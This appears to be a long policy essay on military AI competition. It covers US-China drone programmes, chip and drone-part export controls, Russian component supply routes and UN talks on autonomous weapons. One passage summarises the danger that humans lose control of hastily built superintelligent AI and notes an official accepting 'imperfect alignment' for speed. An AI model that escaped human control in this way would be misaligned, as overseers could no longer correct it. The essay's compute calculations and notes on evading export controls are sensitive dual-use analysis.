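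In September 2026 the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. A new command is a larger commitment than a speech because it creates posts and careers that depend on autonomous weapons. But armed forces also reorganise around weapons that have proved themselves in combat, as drones had by then in Ukraine and Iran, so the command may not be a response to a rival. The LUCAS drone is weak evidence of a race with China because it is a copy of an Iranian drone.

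### The Beijing parade and the drones from Ohio

The most specific claim that one rival reacted to the other concerns the parade in Beijing in September 2025, where the PLA showed drones that could fly alongside piloted fighters. According to Frenkel and colleagues, Pentagon officials concluded that the American programme for such aircraft lagged behind China's, and pressed companies to speed up. In March 2026 Anduril, a Californian arms start-up, began making a similar drone called Fury at a new factory near Columbus, Ohio, three months ahead of schedule.

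Only unnamed officials link these events. Three defence and intelligence officials described the Pentagon's conclusion, and one defence official said the early start was part of an effort to close the gap. They may well be right, and officials often cannot discuss such things openly. But Anduril and people in the Pentagon who want more money for drones benefit when the public thinks China is ahead. The Pentagon did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

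The dates also limit how much the parade can explain. The US Air Force chose Anduril to develop this kind of drone in April 2024, and the company announced the Ohio factory in January 2025, eight months before the parade. At most, then, the parade sped up existing plans by three months. Companies also finish early for other reasons, such as wanting the next contract.

It is unclear which country was reacting to the other. An experimental American drone of the same general type, the XQ-58 Valkyrie, first flew in 2019, so the Chinese aircraft may have been partly a response to American work. Intelligence officials told the New York Times that operatives from the United States, China and Russia study one another's factories, displays and arms deals. This is evidence that the rivals' policies depend on each other, as Wallace's condition requires. In Richardson's terms, k and l are probably above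 zero, but a three-month change in one production schedule does not suggest that they are large.

### Wars, markets and lobbying

Researchers have long doubted that countries buy most of their arms in reaction to rivals. Smith cites the political scientist Dieter Senghaas, who called the action-reaction scheme "at least highly dubious, if not completely false" and thought that countries arm mainly for internal reasons. There are at least three other explanations for the growth in military AI.

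Demand from current wars is the best-supported explanation. Jamming pushed Ukraine and Russia towards terminal guidance, which they would have needed whatever the United States and China were doing. The war with Iran created demand for targeting software. The United States' targets included 2,000 command centres and 1,500 air-defence targets, according to White House figures cited by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. At more than 300 strikes a day, commanders had reason to want help with targeting paperwork even if no rival had such software. The institute expects AI-supported targeting to intensify arms competition in turn, as other countries see what it makes possible.

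Commercial progress explains why the technology was available. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races*, from a Washington think tank, points out that profit drives most AI innovation and that the leading companies are not building weapons. When phones and cars make image recognition cheap, every army can afford more of it, and all of them may start buying at about the same time without reacting to one another. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) warns that military investment could in turn split the market into incompatible national systems and leave it more exposed to geopolitical tension.

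The evidence on lobbying is more mixed. Arbel and Tokson quote the head of a technology trade association, who called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws "important in the race against China". The ban would have helped the association's members whether or not there was a race. CEPA writes that there are so many statistics on AI that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants". So companies have a motive to talk about a race and plenty of statistics to choose from. It is harder to show that their lobbying led the Pentagon to buy a particular weapon, and officials who already worried about China may have needed little persuading.

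The importance of each explanation varies by programme. Immediate military needs influenced Maven and LUCAS more than Chinese AI did, while China considerably influenced Replicator and the drone wingmen. The United States and China are competing, and each sometimes changes its plans because of the other, but the public evidence does not show the strong reactions on both sides that a runaway race would require.

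### Smaller wars and great-power competition

Kempkey and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated too much on war between great powers and neglected the smaller wars that can lead to one. They describe several ways this can happen, one of which involves military AI. In a smaller war, armies test new weapons under real conditions. Other countries see the results, copy what works and worry about what their rivals have learned, and the great powers then compete harder.

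The paper rates it "likely" that smaller wars speed up competition in military AI, which means a probability of roughly 55 to 75% on the British intelligence scale it uses. The rating covers only the direction of the effect, not its size. The paper does not estimate the risk of great-power war, so it cannot show how much smaller wars add to that risk. According to the paper, whether faster competition makes such a war more likely depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attackers or defenders.

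The first half of the argument is convincing. Ukraine has been what Horowitz calls "a laboratory for the world", and the United States built LUCAS by copying a weapon it had seen others use. There are also many wars to learn from. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since the series began in 1946.

The argument that this learning leads to a race is weaker. Two countries may both copy a useful weapon from a third country's war without reacting to each other. In Richardson's model, a lesson of this kind mostly raises g and h, the reasons to arm that do not depend on the rival. If both rise from 2 to 3 in the calmer example above, each country's build-up still stops, but at 15 instead of 10. A smaller war would start a runaway race only if it also raised k and l, which measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's weapons.

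If Chinese officials watched American targeting software in Iran and concluded that the PLA could not survive without the same, they might react more strongly to every later American programme. Kempkey and colleagues make this plausible but do not measure it. They also acknowledge that some of their routes share a common cause, the spread of AI, which could therefore be counted twice.

### The race for frontier AI

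When American politicians talk about the AI race, they often mean the most advanced general models, not weapons. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. The White House later called its AI plan "Winning the Race". Arbel and Tokson note that the plan covers economic benefits and global standards as well as military benefits.

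Competition over frontier models and competition over AI weapons involve different technology, since the models on weapons are small and narrow. A country could lead in frontier models and still have few useful drones, or, like Russia, have many useful drones without leading in frontier models. In their essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Horowitz and Kahn complain that confusion between the two competitions is already affecting legislation, including the Senate's draft defence bill.

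The distinction holds for today's weapons but might not if AI becomes much more capable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Some writers think the first country to have it could dominate the world, for example by finding an enemy's nuclear submarines or building a missile defence that stops every missile. If so, frontier research would be the most important arms programme. James Fearon, a political scientist cited in the paper, doubts that superintelligence would bring such dominance and expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

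Arbel and Tokson doubt that anyone could stay ahead for long. They see no finish line in AI because rivals copy each advance so quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to spend extra computing time on reasoning before it answers. The company revealed little about its methods, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Anthropic has also accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models.

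Some leads do last. Arbel and Tokson name stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where a few countries or companies have stayed ahead for decades. They think these cases differ because the advantage lies in factories and hard-won manufacturing skill. They also consider AI that improves itself, which might let a small lead grow very fast, but they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow that improvement. This is probably the main point of disagreement, because a lead of a few months is worth little unless self-improvement avoids such limits, in which case it could be decisive.

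There is also some doubt whether both countries are in this race. Rendall and colleagues write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, the competition for superintelligence is mostly one-sided for now. In Richardson's model, a build-up levels off when only one side reacts, but American companies may keep going because they are competing with each other.

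### The dangers of believing in a race

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence. The United States could lose it, the race could start a war, or humans could lose control of AI built in a hurry. The third danger applies most directly to frontier AI, but people have made a similar argument about weapons. They argue that believing in a race can do harm even if there isn't one, because it encourages haste.

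Scharre expects most of the harm from haste to come from inadequate testing. Neural networks often fail in unfamiliar conditions, so an army that fields them before finishing its tests will have more accidents, and an accident with a weapon might start or widen a war. His main historical example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under time pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000 an Osprey entered that condition and crashed, killing 19 people.

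The example shows that deadlines lead to shortcuts, but the programme manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so it does not show that arms races in particular make weapons less safe. There is better evidence that officials now accept the trade-off between speed and safety for AI. Hegseth said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He used "imperfect alignment" to mean AI that does not quite do what people intend.

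The speed of fighting is another worry. If one side lets machines decide faster than people can, the other may feel it has to do the same, even if the machines decide badly. Scharre calls this an arms race in speed and compares it to automated share trading, where programs have caused sudden crashes within minutes. Stock exchanges can halt trading when that happens, but nobody has that power in a war. He told Rodriguez that he expects the shift to machine decisions to take decades. Air-defence systems with automatic modes have already caused a few accidents, including Patriot missiles hitting friendly aircraft in 2003.

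Belief in a race can also help to create one. If American officials assume that China is racing and spend accordingly, Chinese officials may see the spending as a threat and respond, and the Americans will then feel they were right. Arbel and Tokson call this a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge, challenges the idea that AI is a contest one superpower can win only if the other loses. Richardson, writing earlier about armaments, thought that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is really defensiveness. In his model, two countries with no grievances against each other can still enter an arms race if each reacts strongly enough to the other's weapons.

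There is reason to expect less harm than this, because armed forces want weapons that work and that they can control, and most are slow to adopt anything new. But a slow program can still be careless. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from first idea to first deployment, yet the Pentagon put it into production before its first test flight.

Assuming there is no race can also be dangerous. If a rival is building a weapon that would give it a decisive advantage, a country that holds back may invite an attack. Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argues that arming is sometimes sensible even if a rival will arm in response. Scharre has never opposed moving quickly, and he writes that the Pentagon's new AI strategy "rightly focuses on speed" but that its procedures for checking whether AI can be trusted will have to catch up (Scharre 2026). In 2021 he advised governments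 to avoid claims of an "AI arms race", because a rival that hears them may skip its own tests.

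## Attempts to control chips and drone parts, 2022–2026

An export control is a law that forbids the sale of listed goods or technology abroad, or requires a licence for it. In 2022 the United States used export controls against both of its main rivals. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February, the United States and its allies restricted sales to Russia of the electronics and machine tools that its arms factories needed, many of them ordinary commercial goods. In October the United States, acting alone, restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips for data centres. A few companies design and make those chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Simple circuits, cameras and motors are much harder to keep from anyone, because they are cheap and far more companies make them.

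### The American chip rules of October 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports of civilian and dual-use goods, issued the chip rules on 7 October 2022. The United States had previously aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in such technology. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) reported that the Bureau now wanted to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", a phrase from a speech by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser.

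The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) wrote in the rule that China was using advanced computers to improve military decisions, planning and logistics, as well as autonomous systems such as those for radar and jamming. It also mentioned their use in designing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles and in the surveillance of Chinese citizens. The bureau cited China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, which comes from the State Council's 2017 plan, so a mostly civilian Chinese document became part of the American case for controls five years later. The rule is a clear case of one rival reacting to the other, though by limiting what China could buy rather than by arming.

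Many older controls applied only if an exporter knew that the goods were for a forbidden use. The Bureau argued that military-civil fusion had weakened such controls, because a seller often could not tell whether a Chinese customer would pass the technology on to the armed forces. It therefore required a licence to sell the listed chips to any Chinese buyer, and said it would refuse most applications. This reasoning holds even if military-civil fusion works as unevenly as the PLA's procurement notices suggest, since the PLA may need only one willing supplier.

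The Bureau of Industry and Security also tried to stop China from making such chips itself. Under the rules described in its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), suppliers needed a licence to equip a Chinese factory that made processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below (smaller numbers generally mean more advanced chips). Similar limits applied to memory chips. The rules also covered some chips that foreign factories made with American technology, which matters because most advanced chips come from Taiwan.

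Setting the thresholds was harder than finding the factories. The first rule restricted chips that combined high processing power with fast connections, so Nvidia sold China chips with slower connections until the Bureau restricted those too in October 2023. Gupta and Reddie point out that Chinese firms trained strong models on chips that the rules allowed, including Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek's R1. But R1 is weak evidence that chips don't matter, because DeepSeek says it used the slower-connecting Nvidia chips, which matched the restricted ones in most other respects.

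### From selling chips to renting them

In January 2025, days before Biden left office, his administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule. It would have let trusted allies buy advanced chips easily, barred rivals from buying them and set quotas for many other countries. Within four months the Trump administration announced it would drop the rule, calling it burdensome to industry and damaging to diplomatic relations.

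In December 2025 the new administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie think this became possible because officials had never defined exactly what the controls should prevent, so a security rule became something to bargain over. Their criticism seems fair for the revenue share, since a payment to Washington does not make a chip less useful to the PLA. But the sales can also be defended on security grounds, because Chinese companies with access to American chips have less reason to develop their own.

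A company that could not buy chips could still rent them in someone else's data centre. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted this as well. Its press release of 15 November, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the aim is to stop companies from evading existing limits through data centres in third countries. "Super intelligence" in the title apparently just means AI.

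According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the main provision was due to take effect on 19 November. It requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company based in China, Macau or another country on an American arms-embargo list. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that share work. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the limit covers customers who train models on behalf of such companies, and that operators already above it have 90 days to get a licence.

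Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. That puts the limit at about 760 chips, close to the TechCrunch estimate of 750 cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At $30,000 each, that many chips would cost about $23 million.

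If 760 H200s ran at 40% of their top speed, a reasonable rate for training, they would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order. So a Chinese company that stays below the limit cannot train a model of that size on rented chips in any useful time, though it could still train a very good model. DeepSeek says the final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 760 similar chips could supply in about five months.

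The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that recipients with American headquarters are exempt but must report monthly. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customer checks, the Bureau will presume that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Enforcement will therefore depend heavily on companies finding out who owns their customers, which is harder than inspecting shipments.

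The legal basis is also uncertain. The Bureau used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, and it had supported a bill to extend its powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests there is disagreement inside the government, because the Bureau described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule could be short-lived, like the Diffusion Rule, which it formally repeals and which the Bureau never enforced.

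### Foreign parts inside Russian weapons

The controls on Russia cover much simpler goods. *Silicon Lifeline*, an August 2022 RUSI study by Byrne, Somerville and colleagues, examined 27 modern Russian systems, including cruise missiles, communications systems and electronic warfare equipment. It drew on technical inspections of equipment that Russia had fired at Ukraine or that Ukrainian forces had captured.

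RUSI's *Russian weapons used against Ukraine contain western electronics* (2022) reported at least 450 types of foreign electronic component in the weapons. Reuters' *Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western* reported that companies based in the United States had made about two-thirds of the components. Two of those companies, Analog Devices and Texas Instruments, accounted for nearly a quarter of all the Western ones. According to RUSI's *Technology Controls Can Strangle Russia*, at least 80 of the 450 types, or about 18%, were subject to American export controls. Many of the rest were the sort of part found in a microwave oven and had not required an export licence.

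Russia had probably bought most of these parts before the invasion. The study is therefore good evidence that Russia depended on Western electronics, but it does not show whether the 2022 controls worked. Byrne and colleagues thought the right policies could make the damage to Russia's military permanent, a view that later evidence only partly supports.

Much of that evidence comes from Conflict Armament Research, whose investigators photograph the markings on a component, ask its manufacturer which customer bought the batch, and try to trace the component from buyer to buyer. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025) covers more than 1,500 requests to manufacturers between February 2022 and April 2025. Russian companies made 36% of the components sampled from Russian missiles, but only 7% of those sampled from Russian drones.

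In a Kh-69 cruise missile that Ukraine recovered in August 2024, 29% of the components dated 2021 were Russian, compared with 90% of those dated 2023. One missile is a small sample, but the change is consistent with Russia being forced to replace imports. The investigators found no such change in Shahed-type drones. They identified the makers of more than 1,400 parts from 20 of these drones, and all but 15 of those parts were foreign. One Iranian Shahed contained a part made in China only about three months before Ukrainian forces recovered the drone.

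### The allied list and Russia's imports

The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan maintain a Common High Priority List of the goods that matter most to Russia's arms factories. The list contains 50 customs codes in six groups.

| Group | Main contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated circuits |
| 2 | Wireless and satellite-navigation equipment, passive electronic components |
| 3A | Other electronic components, navigation equipment, digital cameras |
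| 3B | Bearings, optical parts and other mechanical components |
| 4A | Equipment for making and testing electronics |
| 4B | Computer-controlled machine tools |

Other laws already restricted these goods, and the list draws the attention of companies and customs officers to them. It seems to cover the right goods, since fewer than 10% of the components in a sample of Kh-69, Shahed-type and North Korean weapons fell outside it. But Hayes considers it poorly targeted because its categories are so broad that they also cover much legitimate trade.

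*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), from the KSE Institute at the Kyiv School of Economics, has the newest figures on whether the restrictions work. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022, so the tracker adds up the sales to Russia that other countries report. By this measure, Russian imports of goods on the list fell by more than half in value and had not recovered by 2025, even though Russia was expanding its arms industry and needed more of them.

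China's share of these imports rose from 25–30% before the war to 75–85%. The Ukrainian government's sanctions envoy puts the share at 60% or more, according to Ukrinform's *Russia receives about 60% of critical components for defense industry from China*, while The Moscow Times (2026) reported a Bloomberg figure of 90%. These estimates probably cover different goods, but all are far above China's 36% share of Russia's total imports.

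The KSE figures probably understate the trade. An earlier edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) warns that sellers have a reason to hide such exports and that the United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5% of the goods in 2023, publishes no usable data. KSE Institute's *How Russia Continues To Import Components For Its Military Production* put imports of critical components at more than $22 billion in the first ten months of 2023, although its definition of these may not match the list.

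The effect also varies by product. Russia struggled to replace integrated circuits, which it used to buy mainly through the Netherlands. It probably lost little access to bearings and optical parts, because it found new suppliers in Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand. Imports of computer-controlled machine tools rose above their pre-war level. The Insider reports that imports of industrial equipment fell by about half in 2024, but that was after a wartime surge, so both findings can be right.

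### Why ordinary parts leak

A European company whose relay turned up in a North Korean missile told Conflict Armament Research that it made the part in huge numbers for many civilian uses, without serial numbers, and sold it through several distributors. It could not see who bought the relay after that, including online, so it had no practical way to tell military buyers from civilian ones.

Enforcing export controls on electronics involves an enormous amount of paperwork. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Chinese Export of Restricted High Priority Battlefield Items to Russia* reviewed more than 295,000 trade records covering 20 months of Chinese exports to Russia of integrated circuits and other top-priority electronics, or nearly 15,000 records a month for one pair of countries and one part of the list of restricted items. Western exports to China and Hong Kong are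 so large that nobody can identify the small fraction that continues to Russia from the totals.

Russia usually gets restricted parts through resale in third countries. According to a KSE study summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, almost all foreign components found on the battlefield come from companies based in countries that restrict sales to Russia. Most of these companies manufacture in other countries, and their products reach Russia through distributors in places such as China, Hong Kong and Turkey. China's large share of the trade therefore does not mean that Chinese companies made all the goods.

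When sanctions close one supply route, buyers can often find another. The Russian electronics company Morion makes oscillators for ballistic missiles and drones. The United States sanctioned it in October 2024 and the EU did so in February 2025, but Morion kept buying parts through a company in China. When Hayes wrote, the United States had also sanctioned the Chinese company, but the EU had not.

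However, pressure on banks can work quickly. In 2023 Russia bought $1 million to $10 million of electronics and similar goods from India in an average month. In July 2024 a senior US Treasury official reportedly warned Indian banks that they could face sanctions. Monthly purchases had risen to $137 million by August, then fell to $7 million in September. Risinger and colleagues think the threat was the main reason for the fall, although India and Russia may have had their own reasons to rebalance their trade.

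Such threats work only if a government keeps making them. The Cipher Brief says the Trump administration imposed no new sanctions on Russia in its first nine months. According to The Moscow Times, European governments hesitate to punish China heavily because they fear economic retaliation.

### What a higher price does to a cheap drone

Suppose controls double the price of a $30 part in a $500 FPV drone. The drone then costs $530, or 6% more. For an average crew that hits its target 15% of the time, the cost per hit rises from about $3,300 to about $3,500. The crew can offset the increase by raising its hit rate to 15.9%.

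An increase in the price of a part has a larger effect when the part makes up more of the total price. A $300 Molniya drone with a $249 Jetson Orin computer costs $549, and doubling the price of the Jetson raises the total by 45%. AI data centres are an extreme case because chips make up much of their cost. Doubling the price of the chips would add $300 million to the cost of buying 10,000.

Russia pays more than other buyers for export-controlled Chinese goods. Between 2021 and 2024, their prices rose by 87% for Russian buyers and 9% for others, according to a Bank of Finland study reported by The Moscow Times (2025). Risinger and Hilgenstock put Russia's premium at about 300% in 2025, or about four times the price China's other customers paid. At that rate, the $30 part costs $120, and the drone costs 18% more.

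The 300% figure may overstate the effect of the restrictions. Russia already paid China a premium before the war, and a single customs code can include both cheap and expensive products, so Russia may be paying more partly because it is buying better ones. Across all its suppliers, Russia has paid less than 50% above the world market price for most of the war. The two figures are measured against different benchmarks, and the lower one is the better guide to what the restrictions cost Russia overall.

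Besides raising prices, controls can hold up production. If a $30 flight controller does not arrive, the other $470 worth of parts goes unused. Buying through intermediaries takes time, which matters when an improvement can be out of date within three weeks. Quality can suffer too, and Conflict Armament Research has confirmed with manufacturers that some of the parts in these weapons are counterfeit. Controls probably made Russia's drones more expensive and fewer in number than they would have been, but Russia still launches thousands every month.

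### China's hold on motors, batteries and magnets

Some cheap parts come from only a few places, most of them in China. China dominates the supply of motors, flight controllers and battery materials, and it makes most of the rare-earth magnets used in small electric motors.

The Chinese government has increasingly used China's position as a supplier. In September 2023 it began to require licences for exports of certain drone engines, infrared cameras, lasers and radios. In October 2024 it sanctioned Skydio, an American drone maker that relied on a Chinese supplier for its batteries. Skydio had to ration batteries to one per drone while it looked for new suppliers. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for magnets containing certain rare earths, and some foreign carmakers soon had to stop production lines.

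A battery or a magnet can be as hard to replace in the short run as an advanced chip. This depends on how many countries make the part and whether their governments want to restrict it. Parts get past China's controls too, partly because China has not tried very hard to stop suppliers from selling drone parts to both sides in Ukraine.

This kind of dependence can also shrink, as it has for Ukraine's drone frames. Buyers who have had to ration batteries have good reason to pay more for a second supplier. The change can take months or years, depending largely on the part, since frames are much easier to make than magnets.

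### Missile rules and drones

The main international arrangement for long-range weapons is the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal understanding from 1987 that has no legal force. Its members should normally refuse to export a missile or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for more than 300 kilometres. They have more freedom to export weapons that fly as far with a lighter payload.

A Shahed-136 can reportedly fly up to 2,000 kilometres, but its warhead weighs far less than 500 kilograms, so only the weaker rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime apply to it. An FPV drone's range is too short for either the weaker or the stricter rules to apply. Very few of the components found in Shahed drones appear to meet the regime's thresholds.

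The regime is unlikely to become much stricter, because it works by consensus and Russia has been a member since 1995. China never joined, although it promised to restrict its missile exports in line with the rules. Members have also relaxed controls on large drones. In 2020, for example, the United States decided to apply the weaker rules to those that fly slower than 800 kilometres per hour.

National laws have similar gaps. EU law covers aircraft "specially designed or modified for military use", but many drones do not meet that description until someone attaches explosives, often just before take-off. Britain has restricted the supply of aircraft parts to Iran since the 1980s, but many British companies don't record which of their products are covered because they do not sell to Iran. A foreign customer can then resell a part and plausibly claim not to have known it was restricted.

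Hayes would rather strengthen rules on end use than add items to the control lists. Under his proposal, a government could require a licence for any item, listed or not, if the exporter had reason to suspect a forbidden use. This would suit drone parts better than a range limit does, but he concedes that it would not apply to factories in countries that do not take part.

### Do compute-based rules miss cheap weapons?

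Gupta and Reddie argue that American officials came to treat the computing power behind a model as a measure of how dangerous it is. Computing power is easier to measure than intent or military use. They say that rules based on it miss small models that are dangerous and cover large ones that are harmless.

A rough calculation supports their argument about drones. Suppose a vehicle-recognition model needs 30 billion operations to process one picture and three times as many to learn from it. Training it on 100,000 pictures, each shown 300 times, takes 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 37 million times fewer than the threshold of 10²⁶ in Biden's executive order. One H200 running at 40% of its top speed could finish in about two hours. A threshold low enough to cover this model would also cover many university projects and factory cameras.

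The critique applies most clearly to autonomous systems, which are only one item on the Bureau's list, and least to simulating a nuclear explosion, which needs large computers. Gupta and Reddie say that computing power has some relevance, but they object to using it as a substitute for deciding what counts as a weapon.

Weaponization would be defined by what a system can do and what its users intend. Independent testers would measure, for instance, how well a model recognises targets in poor-quality images or under jamming, and what hardware it needs to do so. If a dangerous task became possible on mid-range chips, the Commerce Department would have to update its thresholds immediately.

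This would give officials a more accurate picture but would not make drones easier to control. Target recognition already works on a $249 computer that hobbyists can buy. If tests lowered the threshold far enough to cover that computer, the department would have to license a mass-market product and would face the same problems it already has with relays and circuits. A workshop in Russia or Iran would not submit its software for testing. Gupta and Reddie acknowledge that developers might learn to pass the tests and that a central testing body could become a bottleneck.

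### Open-weight models and the lead that chips can buy

Chip controls lose some of their effect when a company publishes a model's parameters, because others can then use the model without training one. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so five can hold the model. In practice a headquarters would use a server with eight, or about $240,000 worth of chips. A country may still be able to get that many even if controls stop it from buying 100,000.

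The value of a lead in frontier AI therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The lag between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 was about four months. If that gap were typical, American forces would have a better model for only a few months before other armies could download a similar one. But one pair of models is too few to establish an average, and the gap may be wider for tasks that public tests do not cover.

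Controls on chips can still affect the lag. Several of the best-known open-weight models come from Chinese companies. A chip shortage could delay those companies' next models, and Russian developers who build on them would have to wait too. Running a model for many users also takes many chips, even if the model is free. The lag hardly matters for small drones, because open-source programs for recognising vehicles were already good enough for Russia to build one into the V2U.

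## Talks on limits for autonomous weapons, 2013–2026

Since 2013, governments have discussed limits on what autonomous weapons may do, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention has 128 members and already restricts mines, booby traps and incendiary weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. They have not added a protocol against a new kind of weapon since they banned blinding lasers in 1995.

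### From informal meetings to a draft

The members agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings of experts, and held one each year from 2014 to 2016. In 2016 they set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At a review conference in December 2021, dozens of countries wanted a ban. Russia, the United States and others opposed negotiating a treaty, and the members only let the experts continue their talks, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021).

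In 2023 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave their group of experts a more definite task, to produce elements of an "instrument" without deciding in advance whether it would be legally binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text", a draft he revised as delegations argued over it. Progress was slow. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, describes a week in which delegates debated a new version of the first section on Thursday and more new wording on Friday.

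Members spent nearly all of the first day of their November 2024 meeting on procedural rules, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. Russia wanted to limit each non-governmental organisation to one statement. The 2025 annual meeting skipped the general debate and lasted 31 minutes.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. They agreed on the characterisation of autonomous weapons described earlier, and that complying with the laws of war requires "control and human judgment". They also kept the outline of what diplomats call the two-tier approach, prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest.

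Months before the report was adopted, Belgium warned delegations against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript of a meeting held the week after the adoption, records several complaints that this had happened. Brazil's delegate said the final text had lost its references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which had been in every earlier version. Austria's delegate said a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. RBC-Ukraine reported that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement for a human to check targets identified by AI before a strike.

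### What Russia, China and the United States want

Russia has been the most consistent opponent of new rules. At the September meeting, its delegate said he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions because existing law already applies to weapons that use AI. He accepted that humans must control such weapons but wanted each state to decide how. Russia also wants the talks to stay in the CCW, where it has a veto, and in 2025 it called moving them to other forums counterproductive.

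The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so Russia cannot block it alone. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reports that in December 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. Russia's delegate had called the draft's purpose unacceptable when explaining an earlier vote on it, as recorded in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024).

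China sounds more favourable to a ban, but it defines the banned weapons very narrowly. In a position paper of April 2018 it listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon:

- it is lethal
- no human intervenes at any point while it carries out its task
- nobody can stop it once it has started
- it attacks indiscriminately
- it learns from its surroundings in ways that go beyond what people expect

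In 2022 China used the same features to separate "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones.

If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would cover almost nothing that exists. It would not cover even the Molniya drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, because there is no sign that its software learned anything in flight. It also would not cover the drone swarms that Chinese officers write about, as long as an operator could call them back. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. China could therefore support a treaty on these terms without giving up much.

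The United States prefers to spell out how existing law applies. In September, its delegate wanted a mandate of several years, with more meetings and separate groups for legal and technical questions. Human Rights Watch lists the United States, India, Israel and Russia among the countries that have repeatedly used the consensus rule to block treaty negotiations. American officials can reply that technical details matter when a definition has to cover both a ship's gun and a drone, but a long technical process also leaves countries free to keep building autonomous weapons.

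### The review conference of November 2026

Before the conference Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. Estimates of support for negotiations vary with what is counted. In August the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members, just over half, that were ready to negotiate based on the experts' text. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says 163 states backed a General Assembly resolution in October calling for negotiations on an "instrument". That word allows for a non-binding text, which probably explains some of the extra support.

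On Monday 16 November Russia objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups. Delegates had to begin informally, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. The Insider reports that Russia also accused the EU of politicising the talks.

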